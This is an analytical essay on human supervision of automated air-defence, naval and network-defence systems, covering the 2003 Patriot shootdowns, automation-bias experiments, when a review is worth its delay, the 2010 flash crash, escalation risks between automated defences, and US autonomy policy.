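A crew can reverse a bad setting only after someone notices that it is bad, and during an attack that person may have only seconds. To stop an error, a supervisor has to notice that the machine is about to act, understand what it is responding to, judge whether the response is wrong, and intervene before it takes effect. If the steps are independent, a supervisor who succeeds at each one nine times out of ten will stop about 66% of the machine's errors, and one who succeeds seven times out of ten will stop about 24%.

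A supervisor may take too long to stop an automated action. In a hypothetical example, an operator needs 2 seconds to notice an alert, 5 to read a track's height and speed, 3 to judge what they mean and 1 to press the hold-fire control, for a total of 11 seconds. If the gun fires 8 seconds after the alert, the operator is 3 seconds too late. On a computer network, a late supervisor can still limit the harm by undoing the automated response.

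### Watching for rare events

Supervisors find it hard to notice errors partly because there are usually none to notice. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with air defence systems, mainly Patriot, which the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. In 2004 he received a general's question about how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He argues from the research literature and his own experience that nobody should expect people to watch an automated system closely for that long.

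The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how rarely operators can face a real missile attack. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, with about 60 Patriot units deployed. Spread evenly, that is one engagement per unit every 200 days. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, so nearly everything the operators saw was friendly.

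Automation can also leave people less able to take over. Operators who no longer control a system directly lose practice, and Hawley says they are slower to detect a problem and act on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), describes an example, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice on the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and so many warnings appeared at once that they had great difficulty recognising what was happening.

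In a large raid the supervisor has too much to do. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested the hypothesis that people short of time rely more on automation to cope. Their participants had to match missiles to missions while the deadlines changed. If the hypothesis is right, supervisors check least when the machine is making the most decisions. Mary Cummings, one of the experimenters, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that decision support systems are especially prone to ethical problems involving automation and accountability, which designers should consider from the start.

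### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to label ten pictures of aircraft each as friendly or enemy, based on the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

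People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and the last figure is for an unusual group, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

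Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

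The cadets also switched more often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) than when they heard that testing was unfinished (4.6%). This made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but it can't adjust for every other difference between the cadets and the civilians, who were surveyed three years earlier.

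Both groups also seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516 trials, so their total seems to include trials in which cadets already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

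In both experiments people made their own judgement before they saw the advice. An air defence operator usually sees the machine's label first, which makes an independent judgement harder. The experiments are only indirect evidence about security analysts, who can look up further records if they have time. The Swedish network test is no more direct, because people there responded to alerts over two hours rather than approving a machine's decisions in seconds.

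### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in Iraq had to judge a machine's output within about a minute. Their main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board considered them very successful at it. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft. The crews therefore hit friendly aircraft in 18% of engagements, but in only about one of every 20,000 friendly sorties. The 18% figure is the relevant one for an operator deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation.

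The first aircraft was a British Tornado, on the night of 22 to 23 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired, believing they were defending themselves. The Tornado's IFF transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly, had probably lost power, although it seemed normal to the two men on board, who both died. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it lacked normal communications with other units; the crew still made the decision to fire.

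The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The computer was using general criteria for anti-radiation missiles that nobody had narrowed to the threat Iraq posed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to American Forces Press Service (2004). The procedures may still have been inadequate, since the crew shot down a friendly aircraft while following them.

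Commanders responded by leaving the computers in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched. Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker instead picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

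An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. He is more convincing than the board, because the officer hadn't meant to launch anything and had only the missile's flight time to work out what had happened. The second look failed because the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do.

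Hawley's 2007 report traces the errors to decisions made long before the war. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training covered little of this. The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, drilled them in routines, and often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has an interest in this explanation, but the Army's own board also criticised the rote training.

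The Defense Science Board puts more weight on equipment. It found that IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units could not reliably share what their radars detected. Expensive equipment doesn't help a crew much if it doesn't show them what the next unit has detected. This weakens the argument in New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* that it is hard to blame the fog of war when leading militaries operate billion-dollar technology.

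### Separating the technology from the training

Comparing two similar systems can help show whether automation alone causes such errors. The Georgetown report by Kahn and colleagues compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can run in manual, semi-automatic or automatic mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

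Both approaches led to fatal errors. Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification, whereas the crew of *Vincennes* overlooked correct data. Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they say that Aegis had identified the Iranian aircraft as civilian, because its recorded data did not prove that. Although the Navy preferred human judgement, a 1991 training manual told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. The same manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

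The comparison is good evidence that training and doctrine affect how far people rely on a machine. It can't show which service had the better approach, because there were only a few accidents and Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles, which leave less time. The technology also differed more than the comparison suggests. Aegis crews can switch on separate rules for different tasks, but Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement.

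The two causes are somewhat easier to separate in Patriot's own history. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used that mode against Iraqi missiles. Engineers also upgraded Patriot in those years, but the mode had been there from the start, and the biggest change was in how much the Army trusted it.

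*Machine Failing* (2024) blames the distance between soldiers and the contractors who write their software, not the crews or automation as such. On an earlier occasion, Patriot lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time without a restart, an error no supervisor could have corrected in seconds. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that soldiers would leave the computer on that long.

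### Does review only add delay?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a human in the loop can make matters worse. If the reviewer repeats all the machine's work, the defender loses the speed that was the reason for using the machine. Otherwise, the reviewer can't know whether the result is right and under pressure will approve whatever appears, so the review slows the defender without reducing mistakes.

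In the article's clearest example, which doesn't involve AI, Microsoft hired Americans to enter changes to government cloud systems for engineers in China, in order to comply with Pentagon rules. The Americans had less technical skill than the engineers and often approved changes they didn't understand. The article also cites reports that Israeli operators, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets they couldn't properly check from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues dispute that example in their study of cadets. They say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

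The argument holds for reviewers who see only the machine's conclusion. But a reviewer can often check a decision without repeating the analysis, because one decisive fact is enough. For example, an analyst who has information the machine lacks, such as that the company has a new backup program, can recognise that program as the "intruder" copying files at midnight without reading a million log records.

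Information that has reached a supervisor but not the computer can outweigh even a high-confidence estimate. Suppose a combat system estimates a 90% chance that a track is hostile, or odds of 9 to 1. An officer has just heard by radio that a friendly jet is returning from that direction. If that message is 20 times as likely when the track is friendly as when it is hostile, the odds fall to 9 to 20, a 31% chance that the track is hostile. Engineers could feed the same message into the computer, but some news will always reach a person first.

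People can also catch gross errors, though the Cipher Brief article says these are becoming rarer. If software proposes to isolate every computer in a hospital at once, a nurse could see that something is wrong. At sea or on land, a supervisor can ask whether any other radar has seen the supposed missile. Someone might have caught Patriot's false track this way, but only if the units had been able to share what they saw.

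A supervisor who can't judge the first action in time may still be able to prevent later ones. *Gettysburg*'s crew, for example, held fire on the third jet. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly isolates one computer a minute. If an analyst notices after ten minutes and stops it, the company loses the use of ten computers in the first hour instead of sixty. Because the software doesn't wait for approval, this kind of review doesn't hinder the response to a real attack unless the analyst stops something.

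### When a review is worth its delay

Whether to wait depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how much damage an attacker does in the meantime. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the cost of a false response, r the share of false responses the reviewer stops, and D the extra damage a real attack does during the review. Review is worth its delay when

(1 − p) × r × F > p × D

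Suppose an alert has a 90% chance of being a real intrusion, isolating a system unnecessarily does 100 units of harm, and a reviewer catches half the false alarms. Review then prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5, units of harm on average. The delay does harm only when the intrusion is real, which is 90% of the time, so review is worthwhile if the delay does less than 5/0.9, or about 5.6, units of harm in those cases. If the alert has a 50% chance of being real, review prevents 25 units on average and is worthwhile if the delay does less than 50 units of harm when the intrusion is real.

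For a reviewer who approves everything, r is zero, and even a short delay is wasted. The rule also has to count the real attacks that a reviewer wrongly dismisses. If the reviewer in the first example dismisses 1% of them, and each causes a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 9. This exceeds the 5 that the review saves, so the company would be better off without this reviewer even if they answered instantly.

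The Patriot record gives a rough value for p. Of the ten targets that American crews engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. With the same reviewer, who catches half the errors and dismisses no real missiles, a delay would be worthwhile if it did less than about 6% as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A ballistic missile that gets through because of the delay may do far more damage than that. The only target the crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it is a reason to check that kind of classification more carefully.

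The same rule applies at sea when a track may be a crewed aircraft. Suppose the combat system puts the probability that a track is a missile at 95%, and the alternative is a friendly jet with two people on board. An officer who checks for ten seconds would recognise the jet half the time. The check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.05 lives, on average. If a hit on the ship would kill 20 sailors, the check is worthwhile only if it raises the missile's chance of hitting by less than 0.05/(0.95 × 20), or about 0.26 percentage points. If the missile is seconds away, waiting would almost certainly raise that chance by more.

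If the track might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, the check saves 7.25 lives on average, and the officer could accept an increase of up to 38 points. If it might again be a jet with two people, but several jets are due back and there is a 50% chance that the track is one of them, the limit is 5 points. When a drone is still eight minutes away, a ten-second delay adds almost no risk, so the officer should check even if a mistake is unlikely.

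A count of lives leaves out the loss of the ship, the wider consequences of shooting down an airliner, and the law. The inputs are also uncertain, though a navy can measure r by inserting false tracks into exercises and counting how many its officers catch in ten seconds. Hawley recommends training on such difficult cases. He reports that the Army added scenarios like those of 2003 to its courses, but similar errors still occurred when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

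### Ways to arrange supervision

Engineers and commanders can place the human decision at different points, and each choice also determines what happens when nobody answers.

| Design | What the person decides | If nobody answers | Delay before the machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | Whether to allow each shot or isolation | The machine does nothing | One review for every action |
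| Timed veto | Whether to stop an action the machine has announced | The machine acts | The length of the veto period |
| Approval per raid or incident | Whether to allow a group of related actions | The machine does nothing | One review for the whole group |
| Limits set beforehand | Which targets and conditions qualify | The machine acts within the limits | None |
| Review between engagements | Whether the machine may continue | It continues, or pauses if someone has set it to | None before the first action |

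Approving each action gives a person the most control, provided there is time. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a request to go up and down the chain of command. There were no more shootdowns and no more missiles to stop, but such a rule is dangerous if the enemy is still firing.

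A timed veto avoids that problem because the machine acts if nobody objects. With the earlier figures of 90% and 100, suppose supervisors catch 20% of false alarms in 5 seconds and 50% in 15. If a real intruder does 0.2 units of damage per second, the 5-second veto gains 1.1 units on average and the 15-second veto gains 2.3. If the intruder does 0.5 units per second, the 5-second veto loses 0.25 units on average and the 15-second veto loses 1.75. Shortening a veto therefore doesn't always make it worthwhile, because it also gives supervisors less time to find the error.

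Some veto periods add no delay. An operator can veto a shot while the gun mount is still turning, and Patriot operators can abort an interceptor after launch. An officer who is fairly sure of a target can therefore fire at once and keep checking while the missile is in flight. This works only if the display makes clear what the missile is aimed at and that it has left the launcher. The F/A-18 case suggests crews may not know this.

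An officer who approves firing on a whole raid can let a gun engage five drones in the time that separate approvals would allow for three. A friendly aircraft could fly into the area after the officer gives permission, so the approval should cover only certain directions, heights and speeds, and expire after a few minutes. Similarly, a network analyst could approve isolating any laptop that runs a particular malicious program.

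Limits set beforehand are the only control that still works when the machine must act within a second or two. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so the military should examine them before it signs a contract. The improvised standby rule for Patriot's launchers supports this argument, because commanders were trying to add a check that the system's automatic mode did not properly provide for. But crews can still change some limits in the field. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which commanders can set up without waiting for new software.

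Reviewing between engagements can be combined with any of the other designs. A crew might let a gun fire at the first fast, low track, then have one officer check for friendly aircraft while the gun searches for the next. That officer needs a separate source of information and the authority to stop the gun without asking anyone. If a second missile is two seconds behind the first, the officer has no time to check, and the limits have to be good enough without it. If the next track is a drone a minute away, the officer can do all four steps before the gun fires again.

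## How automated defences can trigger one another or widen a conflict

An officer who checks tracks between engagements supervises only one side's system. The enemy may have automated defences too, and each system may treat the other's response as a new attack. No such loop between armed forces has been well documented, so the best evidence comes from the stock market.

### The flash crash of 2010

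On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within 20 minutes. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, another share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two regulators that investigated, writes that there was "no one culprit", but he dates the shock to this sale.

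The program's only rule was to aim to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the joint report by the regulators, the CFTC and SEC. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers rarely hold anything for long, did much of the buying. Their computers soon began selling the same contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

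This trading raised the volume that the selling program used to set its pace. Suppose volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute because computers are passing the same contracts around. The 9% rule then raises sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, although no new buyers have appeared.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Some shares kept trading at prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000, and most recovered by 3 pm.

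Programs that are stable on their own can become unstable when they interact. Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2020), in *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability*, modelled automated traders with simple, stable strategies and found that an unexpected delay in messages could set off violent swings between them. Each trader was reacting to market data that its own earlier orders had helped to create, so testing either program separately would not have revealed the problem.

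### When one defence sets off another

A similar loop could form between two defences. Suppose side A answers each hostile act it detects with a response *a* times as strong, and side B does the same with a factor *b*. Each full exchange multiplies the strength of the responses by *a* × *b*. If both factors are 1.2, the responses become 38 times as strong after ten exchanges, which take 20 seconds at two seconds each. If B's factor is 0.7 and A's is still 1.2, the product is 0.84, and the responses fall to 17% of their original strength after ten exchanges. One side can therefore stop the loop by itself if it holds back enough to keep *a* × *b* below 1.

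The loop also requires each side's response to meet the other's conditions for acting. Two warships with Phalanx guns in automatic mode can sail past each other without either gun firing, because each gun reacts only to objects flying towards its own ship. The risk of a loop grows if one ship sends interceptor drones towards an incoming raid and the other ship's combat system classifies them as attackers.

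On networks, a loop can start without any hostility. Suppose a company's software flags a partner's server as suspicious and starts dropping its messages. The partner's server gets no answers, so it sends each message three more times. The company's detector measures four times the traffic and blocks the partner's other servers as well. An engineer at either company could resolve this with a phone call, but customers of both may lose service before anyone makes that call.

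### Scharre's "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon, fears that armed forces could produce a "flash war". He argues that competing militaries automate to keep up with each other, until machines act and react too quickly for people to control the escalation. In Foreign Policy (2018), he points out that regulators can halt a falling stock but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". He used the comparison again in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, where he raised the flash war as a question rather than a prediction.

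Ending such a war could be harder than ending a crash. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), where Scharre works, warns that people who hand operations to machines to keep pace might lose control over escalation and find it harder to stop the fighting. It says some Chinese scholars have a similar idea, which they call a battlefield "singularity".

Scharre is right that war has no equivalent of a stock exchange. After the crash, American regulators first tried five-minute pauses for any share whose price had moved sharply, but single mistaken trades kept setting them off. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, which blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes it until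 the next day.

These halts work because they apply to everyone. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) argues that a pause at one exchange fails if computers can go on trading at another, and gives the crash as an example. Two navies have no common authority that could pause both their weapons, and neither would want to be the only one to stop. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades after the crash, but a missile hit can't be reversed.

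In other ways, though, the comparison makes war look faster than it is. A trading program can keep sending orders for hours, while a close-in gun soon runs out of ammunition and a drone can take minutes to arrive. A fight between two ships could get out of control within a minute, but spreading it across a region would take hours, because commanders would have to move forces and give new orders. The flash war argument is therefore strongest for cyber attacks, jamming and short-range fights, where weapons take effect almost as fast as machines decide.

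### Provoking a defence into harming its owner

An enemy can exploit an automated system without having one of its own. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, in connection with the 2010 flash crash. They alleged that before the crash he placed about $200 million of orders he never meant to fulfil. Other traders' programs reacted to these orders as if they were real. The futures regulator held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in the market, although critics doubted that one man trading from his parents' house could have caused so much damage.

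Any automatic defence with a known trigger is open to this kind of abuse. If a company locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows its employees' user names can lock them out without stealing a password. An intruder who imitates an attack to get healthy servers isolated exploits the same weakness. Attackers gain most when a little effort sets off a lot of disruption, so the most tempting targets are the responses that interrupt the most work. Before a system takes such a step, the company should require evidence that an outsider can't easily fake, such as a record from inside the server.

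The cheapest way to weaken a ship may be to make it use up its missiles. A destroyer that carries 60 interceptor missiles and fires two at every drone would empty its launchers against thirty cheap drones, some of them perhaps unarmed, and have to return to port. If the combat system instead used guns against slow drones that were far enough apart for the guns to handle safely, the same raid would use up few missiles or none. But an attacker who learns of this rule can send drones in tight groups, so the crew must be able to change it.

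Provocation can also draw in other countries. An enemy might fly a drone close behind an airliner or launch it from beside a neutral ship, hoping that the defender hits the airliner or ship instead. The defender could lose an ally as a result, while the enemy would lose only one drone.

### From stopping an attack to striking its source

A counter-attack targets the supposed source of an attack, unlike interceptors and containment, which act on the attack itself. The defender therefore also has to identify the source, and an automatic system can easily get this wrong.

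Intruders usually work through other people's computers. Suppose an attack passes through three hijacked machines, and the victim's logs show only the last. To find the attacker's own machine, investigators have to trace three more steps. If each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole trace is right about half the time, and even a correct trace doesn't reveal who was using the machine. Software that struck back at every computer sending the Slammer worm would have attacked the worm's victims.

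Even a correctly traced attack may not come from an enemy. An automatic counter-attack during the Hugging Face intrusion could have hit OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its test had gone wrong. OpenAI's defences might well have treated the counter-attack as unprovoked.

The best-known claim about automatic counter-attack is Edward Snowden's account of MonsterMind, a US programme. Snowden, a former contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* in 2014 that it would look for the beginnings of foreign attacks in internet traffic, block them, and be able to counter-attack without human involvement. He worried that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States would then hit a Russian hospital. The NSA declined to comment. Snowden's account describes a programme in development and doesn't establish that the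 NSA ever used it, and no public evidence shows an automatic strike.

The case against such a programme holds whether or not it existed. The earlier rule for responding to an alarm applies here. Suppose a mistaken counter-attack would do 1,000 units of harm. If an intrusion would also do 1,000 units of harm and only a counter-attack could stop it, the defender would need to be at least 50% sure of the source before striking back. If the defender has already blocked the intrusion, and striking back would prevent only another 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 99%. Defenders can usually block an intrusion within seconds, so there is seldom a reason to let a machine strike back.

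A flood of traffic is a partial exception, because it can fill a company's connection before reaching the company's own software. But the company's internet provider can still filter the flood upstream without attacking anyone's computer.

A ship must intercept an incoming drone quickly, but striking the launch site is seldom urgent. Suppose someone launches a drone from a truck 100 km away, and the ship first detects it at 26 km. By then the drone has been in the air for almost 25 minutes, and the truck could be more than 20 km from the launch point. Destroying the truck wouldn't stop that drone, though it might prevent later launches. That can be a good reason to strike, but officers can take several minutes to decide without losing much.

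The launch location is also uncertain. A drone can change course on the way, so its heading may point back to a fishing village instead of the launch site. Even if it flew straight, an error of 5 degrees in the measured heading would move the estimated launch point by more than 6 km. A ballistic missile's path gives a much more accurate launch point, but it doesn't show who else is near that point.

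Some attacks have no separate launch site, so stopping the threat is much the same as striking its source. This was true of the Iranian boats that US helicopters sank in the Strait of Hormuz in May 2026, which were crewed craft interfering with the destroyers.

### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

The American research institute RAND explored these dangers in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its researchers ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give them. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the game.

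In the game, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States and Japan held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. On the advice of an AI system, China then blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, a move that baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

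The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at their fleets, whose defences stopped only some of them. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

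RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but none of the main steps in its account obviously depended on decisions made within seconds. The American side misunderstood a move that an AI had recommended, and China seems to have regarded attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk. The one clear use of fully automatic missile defence before the shooting started did not provoke anyone.

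How each side divided roles between people and machines may have mattered more than speed. China let machines make many of its decisions, which made its actions hard for opponents to interpret, but it put people in the line of fire, which made its losses painful. The United States and Japan did roughly the opposite, leaving decisions to people and putting machines in the line of fire. According to the foundation, RAND considered this arrangement less likely to cause escalation, but it let China take the initiative.

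One game can't show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the blockade or spared the submarine, and RAND had no matching game without autonomous systems for comparison. It calls the study exploratory and recommends more scenarios. More recent games haven't settled the question. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. League and Dawson expected escalation, but the players avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. That game tested the judgement of AI players over several turns, so it provides little evidence about weapons that react in seconds.

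### How interception can calm a conflict

An attack that fails gives the victim less to avenge. In April 2024 Iran launched roughly 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them. Israel answered days later with a small strike, and the exchange ended there for the time being. If a missile had killed hundreds of people, such restraint would have been much harder. According to the Sasakawa article, air defence is also less likely to escalate a conflict than offensive systems are, partly because a person can often still intervene.

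Faster automatic engagement can lower the risk of a wider war if it makes interception very reliable and doesn't hit airliners or friendly jets. A defence that stops each drone 90% of the time lets at least one through in about 65% of ten-drone raids. At 99%, that falls to about 10%.

Successful defences give leaders time and a choice of how to respond, but leaders can still choose to strike. In September 2026 US forces destroyed five tankers belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard after Iran had targeted an American warship. A government may retaliate to deter the next attempt, and an attacker whose drones never get through may send more of them.

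Similarly, a country has less reason to retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed ship or aircraft, but an enemy may attack one more readily for that reason, as China did in the wargame.

### Practical brakes

Banning automatic counter-attack is the least burdensome way to limit escalation, since a defender rarely loses much by waiting for a person to approve a strike on the source. The ban also removes the response most likely to trigger the other side's automated defences. A state can adopt it without trusting its enemy, because its own defences still stop incoming attacks.

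Rate limits need more care, because a five-minute pause would be fatal for a ship under attack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, sees stock-market circuit breakers, which pause trading, as a promising model for military AI. For a ship, a better limit would restrict only the actions that widen a fight, such as engaging at long range or jamming a whole area, and leave the last layer of defence running. If a ship has automatically engaged ten distant tracks in a minute, for example, an officer might have to approve the eleventh, while the close-in gun could still fire without approval.

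Geographic limits work well in open water. A ship might allow automatic fire only within 20 km, which prevents its machines from striking a coast 100 km away. The Strait of Hormuz is only about 39 km wide at its narrowest, so a 20 km limit around a ship in the middle would reach both shores and include neutral shipping. Crews there need much tighter limits and less time in automatic mode. The equivalent limit on a network is that the software may act only on machines and accounts its owner controls, wherever they are, including those in a rented data centre abroad.

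Authority should also expire, because a setting that made sense during a raid can be dangerous the next morning when airliners are flying again. An enemy who knows the timetable could attack just after the authority expires, so the system should fall back to a narrower defence, such as firing only at fast, low-flying missiles. It should also warn the crew beforehand so that they can renew the wider authority.

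Crisis channels are too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts 20 seconds, but they can help prevent another. A government could use a crisis channel to explain that a gun had malfunctioned and offer the recorded data as evidence. The message has to reach people who can change the machines' settings, because RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate.

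States have made a modest start on shared rules. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points to a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons, and to a political declaration on military AI that sixty countries have endorsed. It also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Breaking Defense reports that a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution led to a similar proposal, which urged Washington to take the lead on rules to keep American and Chinese uncrewed craft from colliding. Such rules would be most useful if they identified which movements each side's machines might mistake for an attack, though navies will be reluctant to reveal exactly what makes their weapons fire.

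## What law and military policy allow a machine to decide

Navies keep the exact conditions for automatic fire secret, but some governments publish rules about which weapons may fire automatically and who has to approve them. The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which works for the US Congress. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it again and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check.

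The main rule of DoD Directive 3000.09 is that engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A captain who sets Phalanx's speed limits, checks where friendly aircraft are and switches the gun to automatic can therefore comply without approving individual shots. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop".

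The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or base from "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target objects and not people. An automatic gun defending its own ship qualifies. A destroyer that fires automatically to protect a tanker 10 km away qualifies less clearly, because the exemption for crewed vessels covers defence from on board. Exempt weapons must still pass tests, and they must finish each engagement within the time and area their commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.

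A weapon counts as supervised if it is designed so that an operator can stop it from firing, even if the operator could not do so in practice. Phalanx has a hold-fire control, so it qualifies even when the operator has no time to use it.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from the first sensor to the shot, as one weapon system. That would be an improvement for ships, because *Gettysburg*'s crew misidentified the jet they shot down, and reviewing the missile alone would have revealed no fault.

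The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it requires no senior review for a program that isolates a Pentagon laptop or for one that attacks a server abroad. The exclusion makes sense for the laptop, but the military has to rely on its other orders and on international law for the attack abroad.

A newer US targeting doctrine, from April 2026, describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require complete autonomy, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even if that is accurate, it has little bearing on ships' guns, because few people would call Phalanx's fixed rules AI.

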